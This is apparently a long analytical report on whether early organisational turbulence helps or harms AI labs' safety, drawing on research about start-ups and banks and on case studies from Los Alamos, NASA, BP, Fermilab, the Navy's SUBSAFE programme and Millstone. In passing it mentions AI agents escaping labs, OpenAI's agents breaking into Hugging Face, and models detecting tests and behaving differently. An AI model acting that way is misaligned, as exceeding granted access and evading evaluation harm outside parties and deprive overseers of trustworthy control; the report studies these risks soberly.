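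If the theory is right, it gives some reason to think turbulence is better early in a lab's life than late. A lab that restructures after two years has far less experience to lose than one that restructures after 20. But a young lab has less money and fewer experienced deputies, so it may be less able to survive the disruption.

Researchers have tested the theory on newspapers, hospitals, airlines, wineries and radio stations, among others. According to Hannan and colleagues, in most of these studies the researchers interpreted their results as supporting it. Nearly all the changes studied were technical, such as a new product, so the results are weaker evidence about changes to the basic deal between an organisation and its staff.

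### What happened to young technology firms

The Stanford researchers, Baron and colleagues, studied that deal directly in 173 Silicon Valley technology firms, typically about six years old. They asked founders how they had originally planned to attach people to the company, choose new staff and control their work, and asked current chief executives how they did these things now. Most of the coherent answers fitted one of five models. In the "commitment" model, for example, the company is like a family and hires people who fit in. In the "star" model, it recruits elite talent and gives it a lot of freedom. The star model was common in research and medical technology and very rare elsewhere. The early AI labs seem to have resembled it.

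The researchers also had usable turnover figures for 101 of the firms, which lost an average of about 13% of their staff each year. Firms that had moved away from their founder's model lost more people. In the simplest version of the analysis, a firm that had changed nothing would lose about 7% of its staff in a year, and a firm that had changed on all three points would lose about 21%. The paper gives this gap as only 3.92 percentage points, rather than about 14, because it leaves out the constant in the regression.

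Companies that changed chief executive also had higher turnover, but the link weakened once the researchers controlled for changes in the employment model. People apparently left because the company had changed the working arrangements they had joined for, and a new chief executive mattered mainly when he or she changed those arrangements.

The losses seem to have been worst among long-serving staff. For each of the three points on which a firm had changed, the share of employees with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share who had joined in the last six months was 5.1 points higher. At an AI lab, long-serving staff are the ones who remember why the first safety rules exist.

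Baron and colleagues didn't know when each firm had changed its model, so they can't rule out that some firms changed it because staff were already leaving. The interviews make this less likely. Many people described a change of culture as divisive, but nobody mentioned a firm changing its culture because too many people were leaving. The researchers still call their findings suggestive rather than definitive.

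The follow-up by Hannan and colleagues tracked 154 of the firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Firms that had changed their founder's model failed at about three times the rate of similar firms that had not. This estimate is very rough because so few firms failed, and its 95% confidence interval is about 1.2 to 9 times. Hiring an outsider as chief executive had no appreciable effect by itself, but that estimate is even rougher and is compatible with more than a fourfold increase in failures.

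Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, those that had changed only their model grew about 5% more slowly in market value each month than stable firms. Over three years, that gap would make a stable firm worth nearly six times as much as one that had changed its model.

These results count against the idea that shocks do little harm when a company is young. But they compare young firms that changed with young firms that didn't, so they don't show whether the same change would have done more damage ten years later. They also measure business success, which may not matter much for safety, since a lab that goes bankrupt in its third year never builds a dangerous model. The loss of experienced staff is more relevant, because it would reduce a lab's capacity for safety work even if the lab survived.

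### Do banks learn from a bad crisis?

Banks are useful for testing whether organisations learn from trouble, because they go through several crises and publish detailed accounts.

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt and markets fell around the world. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) examines how 347 American banks that existed both then and at the end of 2006 did in the next crisis. The banks hurt most in 1998 should have done better in 2007 and 2008 if banks learn from a bad experience, but should have suffered again if the cause was a way of doing business that they kept.

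The banks whose shares fell more in 1998 also tended to do worse in the 2007–08 crisis. For every extra percentage point a bank's shares had lost in 1998, they lost another 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. About 7.5% of the banks had failed by the end of 2009, and the chance of failure was about five percentage points higher for a bank whose 1998 loss was 12.5 points (one standard deviation) larger.

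Most of this pattern came from the fifth of banks that had done worst in 1998, and from larger banks. Having the same chief executive in both crises, as 43% of banks did, made no detectable difference. The banks that did badly in both crises relied more on short-term borrowing, had more debt and had grown faster beforehand. Fahlenbrach and colleagues quote the head of Lehman Brothers as saying in 2008, "We learned a ton in '98," but the bank collapsed that September.

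Bouwman and Malmendier (2015), in *Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from American bank data for 1984 to 2010. Banks that had survived a period of undercapitalisation, or having too little of their owners' money to absorb losses safely, tended to hold more of that money afterwards. They also took less risk 10 to 25 years later, as measured by bad loans and swings in earnings.

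Banks that had only watched many others fail instead became less careful. If AI labs are similar, a lab won't get the benefits of an early shock by watching a rival go through one.

Both studies can be right, because a bank can learn from a crisis and still be riskier than its competitors. Suppose one bank starts with a risk of 10 and another with a risk of 4. The first does badly in a crisis and cuts its risk to 7, while the second changes nothing. Despite its improvement, the first bank will still do worse in the next crisis. Fahlenbrach and colleagues compared banks with each other, so they would find that the same bank suffered twice and might miss the improvement.

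The kind of trouble may also matter. An undercapitalised bank has an obvious problem and solution, and regulators can restrict what it does until it raises more capital. A bank whose shares fell in 1998 could blame the fall on Russia's financial crisis. Its shares probably recovered quickly, since the average bank's rose by 18% in the six months after their lowest point. The quick recovery might have encouraged banks to forget the crisis, although Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no sign that those with the strongest recoveries did worse later.

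Some banks may also have understood the danger and accepted it. Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that a risky business model can be best for shareholders if the profits in good years outweigh the expected cost of failing. An AI lab's owners could make the same calculation.

A crisis can also teach something other than caution. *Hereafter* (Greve and Yue, 2017) studied two bank panics 14 years apart. Banks that learned in the first panic that their communities did not trust them were less likely to ask those communities for help in the second, and preferred to rely on arrangements with other organisations. They had learned whom to turn to in a panic rather than how to avoid one. Founders who come through a fight for control might likewise learn to find allies before the next fight without improving their safety tests.

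### Who remembers the lesson?

People carry some lessons from a crisis into later jobs. *CEOs' Prior Professional Experiences and Bank Risk* tracks the careers of 658 American bank chief executives from 1992 to 2022. It found that those who had earlier held a more junior job at a distressed bank ran banks with more capital and more cash available. Recent bad experiences had more influence than old ones, and good experiences had none.

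If an organisation's lessons are held in its staff's memories, it loses them when those staff leave. David and Brachet, in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, found that when ambulance companies lost what they had learned, the departure of experienced staff accounted for twice as much of the loss as the fading skills of those who stayed. Berger and Udell (2003), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, suggest that something similar happens in lending. They hypothesise that loan officers get worse at spotting bad loans as time passes since the last wave of defaults, so banks relax their standards just as the next wave is building.

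Suppose an early shock does 10 units of harm to a lab. The lab also learns a lesson that, if remembered perfectly, would cut the expected loss from a later danger from 100 units to 80. If that danger arrives five years after the shock, the shock is worth having only if the lab still remembers more than half of the lesson by then.

If only the staff who were there remember the lesson, and 30% of them leave each year, about 17% of it (0.7⁵) is left after five years. It then prevents about 3 units of harm, much less than the shock caused. If the lab writes the lesson into binding rules and 90% of it survives, it prevents 18 units. The table adds the turnover rates from the Stanford study.

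| Where the lesson lives | Share left after five years | Harm avoided | Net result after the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 30% of whom leave each year | 17% | 3.4 | −6.6 |
| Staff, 21% leaving (founder's model completely changed) | 31% | 6.2 | −3.8 |
| Staff, 13% leaving (average Stanford firm) | 50% | 10.0 | 0 |
| Staff, 7% leaving (founder's model unchanged) | 70% | 13.9 | +3.9 |
| Binding rules | 90% | 18.0 | +8.0 |

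The units are invented, but the Stanford rates show that an organisation can lose what it learned from a shock. If the shock changes the terms that attracted the staff, more of them leave, and those who remember it best may leave first. At the Stanford firms, the extra departures would be enough to turn a small gain into a small loss.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, since experienced staff teach newcomers before they leave. It is probably too optimistic about rules. People can ignore a written rule, and whoever wrote it can usually cancel it, so a lab's own policy is much less binding than a law or a contract with outsiders. By contrast, after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, the US Navy introduced certification rules that individual crews and shipyards could not waive for convenience.

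The same arithmetic applies to bad lessons. Suppose staff learn from an early fight to hide disagreements from the board, and this habit makes the later loss a fifth larger. The habit fades as staff turn over, and after five years it adds only about 3 units of harm. If the winners of the fight have written it into the lab's structure, it adds 18. A young lab should therefore check that its lessons are good before writing them down, though it may be least able to judge this just after a bitter fight.

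### OpenAI's shocks of 2018 and 2019

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders thought it would need far more money than donors were likely to give, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. They disagreed about who would run it. Musk wrote that September that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would be temporary, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI releases emails showing Elon Musk asked for control of the company*. Sutskever objected that such a company would let Musk "become a dictator" whenever he liked.

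OpenAI published a timeline giving its side of what followed. OpenAI says it refused Musk's terms because control by one person would be contrary to its mission. In January 2018 Musk said that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged with his car company, Tesla, and in February he resigned as co-chair. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. Musk was suing OpenAI when it published the timeline, so it had every reason to choose the most flattering facts, though the emails do support its claim that he wanted control.

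The founders' quarrel did outsiders very little harm. OpenAI's models were still too weak to do much damage, and nobody has linked Musk's departure to a safety incident. That fits the claim that early turbulence helps. The quarrel also revealed that the founders had never agreed on who would control a profit-making OpenAI. The 2019 structure settled this by putting the non-profit's board in charge of the company, which in effect turned Sutskever's objection to a dictator into a written rule.

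OpenAI's board still had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, and used it. But staff and Microsoft reversed the decision within days, so that power had lost much of its practical force. The founders had guarded against someone who openly demanded control, but were much less prepared for a popular chief executive whom the company could hardly function without.

The evidence on whether the people who prevailed in 2018 set OpenAI's priorities is mixed. OpenAI became much more commercial after Musk left, but the move towards profit had begun before he left, and he had wanted a profit-making company too. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* states that he asked for a majority of the shares and told the others he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Brockman wrote in his journal in November 2017 that OpenAI couldn't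 credibly claim to be committed to a non-profit structure if it meant to become a benefit corporation within months.

Musk's departure can't explain much of OpenAI's need for money either. He put in $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In December 2018 he told OpenAI that it had to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". Even if he had stayed, OpenAI would probably have had to look for other investors.

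OpenAI also probably did not lose a cautious founder when Musk left in 2018. He had warned for years about the dangers of AI, but he later started xAI and told its staff that velocity was what mattered. If he had won control of OpenAI in 2017, it might have had no independent board.

The change of 2019 looks more harmful, at least if OpenAI resembled the Stanford firms. It altered the terms of employment for staff, many of whom had joined a non-profit and now worked for a company with investors to satisfy. Less than two years later, several of OpenAI's most senior and cautious researchers left to found Anthropic. Baron and colleagues would lead us to expect such departures among a company's long-serving staff. However, Dario Amodei has denied that he left because of the change, and his quarrels with Altman might have driven him out even if OpenAI had remained a pure non-profit.

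### Anthropic and DeepMind

Anthropic looks like the opposite case, with founders who arrived together and have mostly stayed. Yet in February 2026, under the same leaders, it dropped its written promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, which is evidence against the idea that a calm start protects a lab's rules. Staff turnover and forgetting can't explain the change, because the people who remembered why the promise existed were still there. They changed it because competition had made it harder to keep.

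Anthropic may not count as a lab without early turbulence, because its founders had lived through OpenAI's and set up their own company with those quarrels in mind, much as the bankers who had worked at a troubled bank later ran safer ones. On this view, some of the benefit of OpenAI's early shocks went to Anthropic.

DeepMind had a different kind of early shock when Google bought it in 2014, about four years after its founding. Its leaders spent years trying to regain some legal independence. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had asked for a separate legal structure, of the kind non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year, and DeepMind remained part of its parent company.

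The failed bid did not cause an upheaval. Hassabis stayed as chief executive for another five years, and the lab kept doing excellent research. But the concern about corporate control never led to a binding rule. DeepMind had no legal power to refuse the merger with Google's Brain team in 2023 or the change of leadership in 2026. Its founders may have relied on their influence inside Google instead of a rule, and such influence shrinks when founders step back.

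DeepMind's experience supports part of the case that early turbulence helps, namely that governance is easier to settle early. The founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company. By 2021 Google had paid for seven years of research and knew how valuable it was. OpenAI's founders settled the question of control before they took Microsoft's money, and got a board with real legal power, despite its weaknesses. But founders can settle governance early without a crisis. DeepMind's could have insisted on independence in 2014 without any quarrel, and Anthropic's wrote their unusual structure into the company from the start.

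### Why three labs can't settle the question

Suppose we ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind by how turbulent their early years were, and then by how safe they are now. Three labs can be ranked in six orders, so even if early turbulence had no effect, the two rankings would match exactly one time in six, which would seem to show that turbulence helps. They would be exact opposites another one time in six, which would seem to show that it harms. So a perfect pattern in one direction or the other would appear a third of the time by chance.

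We couldn't draw up the rankings with much confidence in any case, because even the labs' counts of escaped agents in 2026 are hard to compare. The three labs also differ in age, ownership and funding, and any of these could have affected safety more than an early quarrel did.

Early and late shocks may also share a cause. The banks that suffered in both crises had grown fast before each one, and growth may have harmed them both times. Similarly, a lab with quarrelsome founders could have an early shock and a late one without the first causing the second. People also study the labs that survived, and hardly anyone would think to include a lab that early turbulence destroyed before it built anything important.

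The Stanford researchers studied over a hundred firms but couldn't determine what caused what, because they didn't know when each firm had changed. A good test of early shocks would need those dates and a record of accidents. Software start-ups in the 1990s had no reason to keep accident records, but older and more dangerous industries have kept them for decades.

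## What nuclear, space and chemical organisations show

Failures at nuclear laboratories, refineries, navies and space agencies can kill people, so investigators have examined them far more closely than anyone has examined an AI lab. Several of these organisations went through an organisational shock before a disaster or just after one. Safety got worse after some shocks and better after others, and the differences may help predict how a shock would affect safety at an AI lab.

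### What makes a comparison fair

We can blame a shock for a decline in safety only if we know that the shock came first. Investigators start from an accident and work backwards, so they can easily give last year's reorganisation more weight than a 20-year-old bad habit.

The shock should also have affected the safety staff or their authority. Replacing a refinery's sales managers may cause turmoil without affecting the people who inspect its pipes.

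AI labs work under pressure from rivals and release dates, so the best comparisons are with organisations that were also in a race or had a schedule to keep. An organisation with no deadline can respond to a shock by slowing down, which would put an AI lab at a much greater disadvantage.

Outside regulation also matters, because a regulator that monitors the work and can stop it may catch mistakes that a weakened safety team misses. A plant that comes through a shock well under close inspection is therefore weak evidence that a lab nobody inspects would do the same.

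AI labs make some mistakes that show quickly and others that can stay hidden for years. Those that show quickly tend to get corrected. If a hospital cuts its night staff and patients start falling out of bed the same week, managers can reverse the cut. But if a refinery postpones repairs, nothing may happen for five years, and managers may conclude that the repairs were unnecessary.

The order of events and the effect on safety staff help show whether the shock caused the harm. Pressure, regulation and the speed of mistakes show how closely an organisation resembles an AI lab.

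### Los Alamos in the 1940s

In August 1944, Robert Oppenheimer reorganised the wartime weapons laboratory he directed at Los Alamos. Physicists had found that reactor-made plutonium would not work in the bomb they were designing, so he moved much of the staff to a different design within weeks. There is no clear sign that the reorganisation made the work more dangerous.

The laboratory's best-known accidents came later. If too much plutonium is in one place, it becomes "critical", meaning that a chain reaction starts and releases a burst of deadly radiation. In August 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian dropped a heavy brick beside a piece of plutonium that was already almost critical. He died in September. The following May, Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over a plutonium core, using a screwdriver to keep the shell slightly open. The screwdriver slipped,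 and he died nine days later, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017).

Oppenheimer and many other leading scientists left between the two accidents. Slotin was about to leave too, and was showing the experiment to the colleague who would take it over. The departures may explain why he was doing the experiment that day, but not why he used a screwdriver. Daghlian had already died from working by hand, before most of the departures, and Los Alamos switched to remote control only after the second death. The accidents seem to have resulted more from a bad habit that nobody stopped than from an organisational shock.

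### Los Alamos after 2011

By the 2000s Los Alamos had a team of specialists in preventing criticality accidents, whose work depended heavily on their personal knowledge. Federal assessors found in 2005 that this reliance did not meet the required standards, according to *Criticality Safety at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Kupferer and McComb, 2013), a review for the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

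In 2006 a group of private companies and the University of California took over the laboratory, which the university had run alone. Two months later the safety board concluded that the laboratory, which had ten criticality engineers, needed more than three times as many. The laboratory's head of nuclear operations replied that the laboratory did not consider an accidental chain reaction "credible".

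In August 2011 technicians lined up eight plutonium rods on a table to photograph them. A few more rods nearby would have started a chain reaction. A supervisor noticed, but told a technician to move the rods by hand instead of evacuating the room. Over the next year or so, 12 of the laboratory's 14 criticality specialists left. Doug Bowen, then its top criticality expert, told the Center for Public Integrity that a senior manager from one of the companies had said he could make more money by replacing the whole team with his own firm's staff. The manager did not answer requests for comment. Bowen had an interest in defending his team, but a government expert group wrote in April 2012 that the specialists "had lost trust in their line management".

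By May 2013 the laboratory had two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts, with help from three part-time contractors. It needed 17, and an expert review estimated that hiring and training the rest would take three to five years.

Workers broke criticality rules 16 times in 2011, 15 in 2012 and 15 in the first half of 2013. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, there would be only about a 3% chance of 15 or more of those 46 violations falling in the last six months, so the rise was probably real. But outsiders found six of the latest 15, so closer inspection could explain part of the increase. Kupferer and McComb suspected the training given after the 2011 near miss was wearing off.

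On 27 June 2013 the laboratory's director stopped work in the plutonium building. Parts of it stayed closed for nearly four years. In 2017 the laboratory still had only 10 of the 27 fully qualified specialists it needed, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. But the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz said it had begun to "turn things around" in 2016.

The near miss and the backlog of safety work both came before the exodus, so it can't have caused either. In 2013, 135 of the laboratory's 513 operations with plutonium and similar materials had no proper safety evaluation, and managers had been promising to fix this since 2006. But the exodus took away the people who could have cleared the backlog. The harm to safety capacity is clearer here than in any other case. The result was a long closure rather than a death, largely because outside inspectors were counting the specialists.

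### NASA before the loss of Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces part of the cause to a decade of upheaval at NASA.

Daniel Goldin became head of NASA in 1992 and continued the job cuts that had started the year before. Between 1993 and 2002 the shuttle workforce fell by 42%, from about 30,100 people to 17,500. The number of NASA's own employees in the programme, who had traditionally cross-checked the contractors' work, fell by 55% overall and from 120 to 12 at headquarters.

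In 1996 Goldin moved control of the shuttle programme from headquarters to the Johnson Space Center in Texas, reversing a reform NASA had made after the Challenger explosion. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, called the move "a safety issue" and resigned when he lost the argument. In the same year NASA began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor. It also cut mandatory inspections by more than half.

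The damage was slow to appear. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), an outside advisory panel concluded in November 1996 that the new contract had not created unacceptable risks. By 1999, after several close calls, another team warned that the desire to reduce costs was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk. NASA decided in 2000 that the cuts had gone too far and started hiring again, but it lost Columbia three years later.

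Managers could not have learned from successful flights whether the cuts were safe. The shuttle flew 87 times without losing a crew between its return to service in 1988 and Columbia's last mission. A run that long would happen about 42% of the time if the risk of losing a shuttle were 1% per flight, and about 17% of the time if the risk were 2%.

Drift is a serious rival explanation, because foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem well before the cuts. The accident record was also better in the turbulent years than before them. NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88, though two accidents are far too few to show that the risk fell. The cuts probably did their harm by removing people and checks that might have challenged this habit. The investigators did not blame change as such, and wrote that "turbulence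 does not necessarily degrade organizational performance".

NASA's experience also complicates the idea that competition causes shocks. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the upheaval partly to the end of the Cold War. Without a Soviet rival, NASA could no longer persuade politicians to raise its budget, but it kept nearly all its ambitions and tried to pay for them by cutting staff. Even without the rivalry, its schedule remained demanding, because the shuttle had to deliver parts of the International Space Station on time.

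### BP's mergers and the Texas City explosion

BP merged with the American oil company Amoco around the start of 1999 and acquired an old refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were in or around trailers that BP had placed near dangerous equipment, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

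BP's Texas City refinery went through large budget cuts in 1999 and 2000, further cuts in 2005, staff reductions and repeated changes of management. The cuts affected training, fire drills and safety meetings. BP did not assess how any of these changes would affect safety, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the explosion would have been less likely if it had. The Board's official report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), also describes internal warnings. A 2002 study warned that a major incident was coming, and one of the key risks recorded for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". Unlike a lab that has lost its experts, BP had the necessary knowledge and failed to act on it.

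However, the refinery was dangerous long before BP owned it. Investigators learned that 39 people had died there in 32 years, according to *Examining Organizational and Safety Culture Causes of the Bp Texas City Refinery*. BP had been in charge for only about six of those years. If the figure includes the 15 people who died in 2005, there were 24 other deaths. The merger may have made a bad refinery worse, or BP may have missed the chance to improve it.

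The federal workplace safety agency regulated the refinery but had inspected its procedures for preventing major accidents only once, according to CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight*.

### Fermilab moves its safety staff

Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, used to have safety officers in each division. They reported to the head of the division and knew the people whose work they checked. In 2016 managers moved them all into one central safety organisation, partly because they thought some divisions' safety staff were not cooperating with it.

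The main account of what followed is *Preparing Fermilab to Carry Out the P5 Plan* (2024), by a group of anonymous whistleblowers critical of the laboratory. The paper reports that the change left people unsure whom to ask about a problem and led some important safety staff to leave. In a 2022 survey, about half of respondents had no more than moderate confidence in the safety staff's expertise. The whistleblowers also present figures showing that safety incidents rose in the years up to 2023. Federal investigators concluded that a construction worker's 23-foot fall in May 2023 was preventable and that several levels of management had failed in their oversight.

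The director replied that some of the document's claims were inaccurate and that the organisation running Fermilab had been working for some time on the problems described in others.

The reorganisation is hard to blame for an accident on a building site seven years later. In the meantime, the laboratory had started very large construction projects, and its government overseers had added demands that took up safety staff's time. The whistleblowers want new management, so they have a reason to link every problem to the current managers. Their most believable claim is the modest one that moving the safety staff broke useful working relationships. They admit that things had improved in the past year or so, and that moving everyone back might cause more disruption.

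OpenAI made the opposite change in 2026, spreading its central risk team's work across other groups. If staff at both organisations ended up unsure who should receive a warning, the cause may be the reorganisation itself rather than either structure.

### The US Navy after the loss of Thresher

The nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, and all 129 people aboard died. According to *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher* (Eccles, 2008), a seawater pipe in the engine room had most probably failed. The U.S. Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive.

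That December it set up SUBSAFE, a programme to certify that a submarine can keep the sea out and recover if flooding starts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board puts the start two months after the accident, so work may have begun before the formal launch. The depth limits applied to each submarine until it was certified.

SUBSAFE was a large and sudden transfer of authority. The officials who set the technical requirements are separate from the managers responsible for budgets and schedules. A manager who wants an exception needs approval from both those officials and another group that checks compliance. The Navy uses the loss of *Thresher* in its training, so people who join decades later learn why the rules exist.

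From the start of the First World War to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, according to NAVSEA, its engineering command. Since then it has lost one, *Scorpion*, in 1968, and no submarine with SUBSAFE certification has ever been lost, according to DVIDS, a military news service. Submarines were already getting safer before 1963, since only three of the 16 sank after the Second World War. But even at that slower rate, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines since 1963.

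### NASA after the Apollo 1 fire

In January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed its three astronauts during a ground test. NASA had closed its small central reliability office by 1963, and since then contractors and individual project offices had handled safety in what investigators later called a "loose federation". This arrangement may have contributed to the fire, though the Columbia Accident Investigation Board doesn't say it did.

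After the fire, Congress created an outside advisory panel on safety and required NASA to set up separate safety offices at its headquarters and human space flight centres. NASA also replaced the manager of the spacecraft programme, redesigned the capsule and flew no astronauts for more than 20 months. It still landed people on the Moon in July 1969, ahead of both President Kennedy's deadline and the Soviet Union.

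No NASA crew died on a space mission for the next 19 years. But the new safety offices got their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee, and the panel could only advise. After Challenger exploded in 1986, investigators found that NASA's safety system had been "silent". The reforms seem to have worked best while people still remembered the fire and the government was funding the Moon race generously.

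### Millstone and the right to complain

The Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut had a reputation for punishing people who raised safety problems. George Galatis, an engineer, had complained that one reactor's spent fuel was being handled in a way its licence did not allow, and *Time* magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996. All three of the station's reactors were shut by the end of that month.

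The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to let them restart until the owner, Northeast Utilities, had fixed the technical faults and the way it treated staff. In October 1996 the commission ordered the company to bring in an independent organisation to monitor how it handled employees' concerns. Northeast Utilities hired a new head for its nuclear business and replaced other senior managers. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, and the company permanently closed the oldest.

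This happened without anyone dying. Millstone is also the only one of these cases in which managers set out to reverse a chilling effect and had to satisfy outsiders that they had done so. The company was under commercial pressure and had been holding down costs as it prepared for competition in the electricity market. But it couldn't sell power from a closed reactor, and the regulator had made staff's freedom to complain a condition of reopening.

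We know less about how much safer Millstone became. Permission to restart shows that the plant met the regulator's conditions, which is weaker evidence of safety than the Navy's 60 years of dives.

### Scoring the cases

| Case | Did the shock come before the change in safety? | Effect on safety staff or their authority | Rivalry or schedule pressure | Outside regulator | How fast mistakes showed | Safety afterwards |
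|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1944–46 | Partly; the first death came before most departures | Unclear | Strong until the war ended | None | At once | Two deaths |
| Los Alamos, after 2011 | Partly; the near miss came first | 12 of 14 specialists left | Bonuses for production | Yes | Within about two years | Worse, then work stopped |
| NASA before Columbia | Yes, but the foam problem was older | Fewer staff and inspections | Tight schedule, no rival | Advisers only | Over several years | Worse |
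| Texas City | Yes, but there were many earlier deaths | Less training and fewer drills | Pressure to cut costs | One major inspection | Over several years | Probably worse |
| Fermilab | Yes, by several years | Moved to a central group | Large projects behind schedule | Yes, and increasingly strict | Slowly | Possibly worse, then better |
| SUBSAFE | Yes | Much more authority | Cold War | Separate authority inside the Navy | In inspections, before a dive | Much better |
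| NASA after Apollo 1 | Yes | New offices, but not independent | Race to the Moon | Congress and advisers | In test flights | Better for some years |
| Millstone | Yes | Protection for people who complain | Cost pressure, and no income while shut | Yes, with power to keep it closed | In inspections | Better |

No case in which safety got worse clearly passes every test, and each has an older problem that could explain much of the harm. The order of events is clearer in the cases where safety improved, because changes can be dated from an accident or a closure.

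### Why the famous cases mislead

Inquiries usually follow disasters and seldom examine organisations that recovered from a shock without one. If another oil company had cut costs after a merger and run its refineries safely for 20 years, nobody would have written hundreds of pages about it.

Looking only at disasters makes shocks seem more harmful than they are. Suppose 60% of large organisations have a merger, deep cuts or a change of leader in any six-year period. Even if these shocks had no effect on safety, about 60% of disaster inquiries would find one in the previous six years. The chance that four inquiries would all find one is about 13%.

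The successes may also mislead, because SUBSAFE and the Apollo reforms both followed fatal accidents, which are rare enough that the next few years often pass without another even if nobody changes anything. At its post-war rate of losses, the Navy had about a 43% chance of going five years after *Thresher* without losing another submarine. Luck is a much weaker explanation for the Navy's record over the decades since.

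A fatal accident also makes reform easier. After *Thresher* sank, it was hard to argue that inspections were a waste of money. A chief executive who reorganises a safety team when there has been no accident lacks that support. SUBSAFE and Apollo therefore show what an organisation can do after a disaster, but provide little evidence about shocks in general. They are more relevant to OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face than to OpenAI after the board dismissed Altman.

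Statistical studies that include plants with no accidents, such as the research on sales of nuclear reactors, avoid much of this problem. Their results are less alarming than the famous disasters suggest.

### What separates the good cases from the bad ones

Every organisation in the table was under some pressure, so pressure alone doesn't distinguish those that improved from those that didn't. The Apollo programme was in the most intense race of all and still improved. Having an outside regulator doesn't neatly distinguish them either. Los Alamos had one, but in 2015 federal officials threatened to fine its managers more than half a million dollars and then waived the fine.

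The clearest difference between the cases is in the authority of safety staff, who gained power or protection in all three cases where safety improved. Where safety got worse, they usually lost colleagues, inspections or their working relationships. This pattern is close to common sense, and anyone scoring the cases already knows how they ended, which could bias the scores. Still, it means the size of an upheaval is a poor guide to the danger. SUBSAFE was a huge change, while Fermilab only moved people to another part of the organisation.

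The organisations that improved also stopped or limited the dangerous work until they had checked it. The Navy kept its submarines in shallower water, NASA stopped flying astronauts, and Millstone's reactors stayed shut. By contrast, the shuttle kept flying and the Texas City refinery kept running throughout their cuts.

But stopping work isn't enough to fix safety problems. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger and created a new safety office at headquarters. It never gave that office the direct authority over safety that the official inquiry had recommended, and the old problems came back. Los Alamos stopped its plutonium work for years and was still short of specialists when the stoppage ended.

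### How far this applies to AI labs

Los Alamos after 2011 is the closest match to AI labs. A few people held knowledge that was hard to replace, and most of them left once they stopped trusting their managers, as some of OpenAI's safety researchers did in 2024. The important difference is that Los Alamos had a target for the number of specialists it needed, and inspectors could compare its practice with written standards. AI labs have no accepted number of safety researchers, so if a lab lost most of a team, outsiders would struggle to tell how understaffed it was. Los Alamos also had no competitor that could take over its work during the closure.

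The Columbia case applies well to AI labs as a warning against trusting a run of successes, especially when a lab's next model is much more capable than its last. The staffing comparison is weaker, because NASA was shrinking while AI labs are growing fast.

Texas City is most relevant to mergers such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI, because a new owner can ask for savings or speed without knowing which safety checks that will weaken. But much of the danger at the refinery came from old equipment and neglected maintenance, so the comparison is weaker for a lab, which replaces its models every few months. Fermilab is a reminder that labs should tell people where to send warnings when a safety team moves. Most of its recorded incidents were injuries at work, however, so it is weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

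SUBSAFE's methods would be hard to copy because engineers can calculate how much pressure a pipe must withstand and then test it, but nobody can yet certify that a model will behave well in every new situation. A lab could more easily copy the separation of powers, by ensuring that whoever can waive a safety requirement isn't the person who has promised a release date.

Apollo shows that an organisation can stop for more than a year and still win a race. But the government kept funding NASA, whereas an AI lab that stopped for 20 months might lose its investors and many of its staff.

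Millstone is the best guide to repairing a chilling effect like the one OpenAI's former researchers described after the dismissals of October 2026. The outside assessors now working with OpenAI resemble Millstone's independent monitors in some ways, but they lack a regulator like the one that backed the monitors and could keep the reactors closed.

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is a much less novel safety problem than many people in the field believe. They see the same warning signs at technology companies as in past disasters, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news". Their argument is convincing for organisations, because people hide bad news from their bosses in much the same way whether they build shuttles or chatbots. It is weaker for the technology, because AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, unlike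 a cracked pipe under inspection. A lab could therefore copy the best practices of the nuclear navy and still approve a dangerous model.

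## Can safety work be made to survive a shock?

A lab's safety work is resilient if it doesn't depend on particular people or teams, or on the goodwill of whoever runs the company. Suppose only one engineer at a lab can interpret its test of whether a model has bioweapons knowledge, and she can delay a release only because the chief executive supports her. The lab may be careful today, but nobody could interpret the test if she left, and she would lose the power to delay releases if the chief executive left. A resilient lab would train a second engineer to interpret the test and put the power to delay in a rule that a new chief executive couldn't quietly drop.

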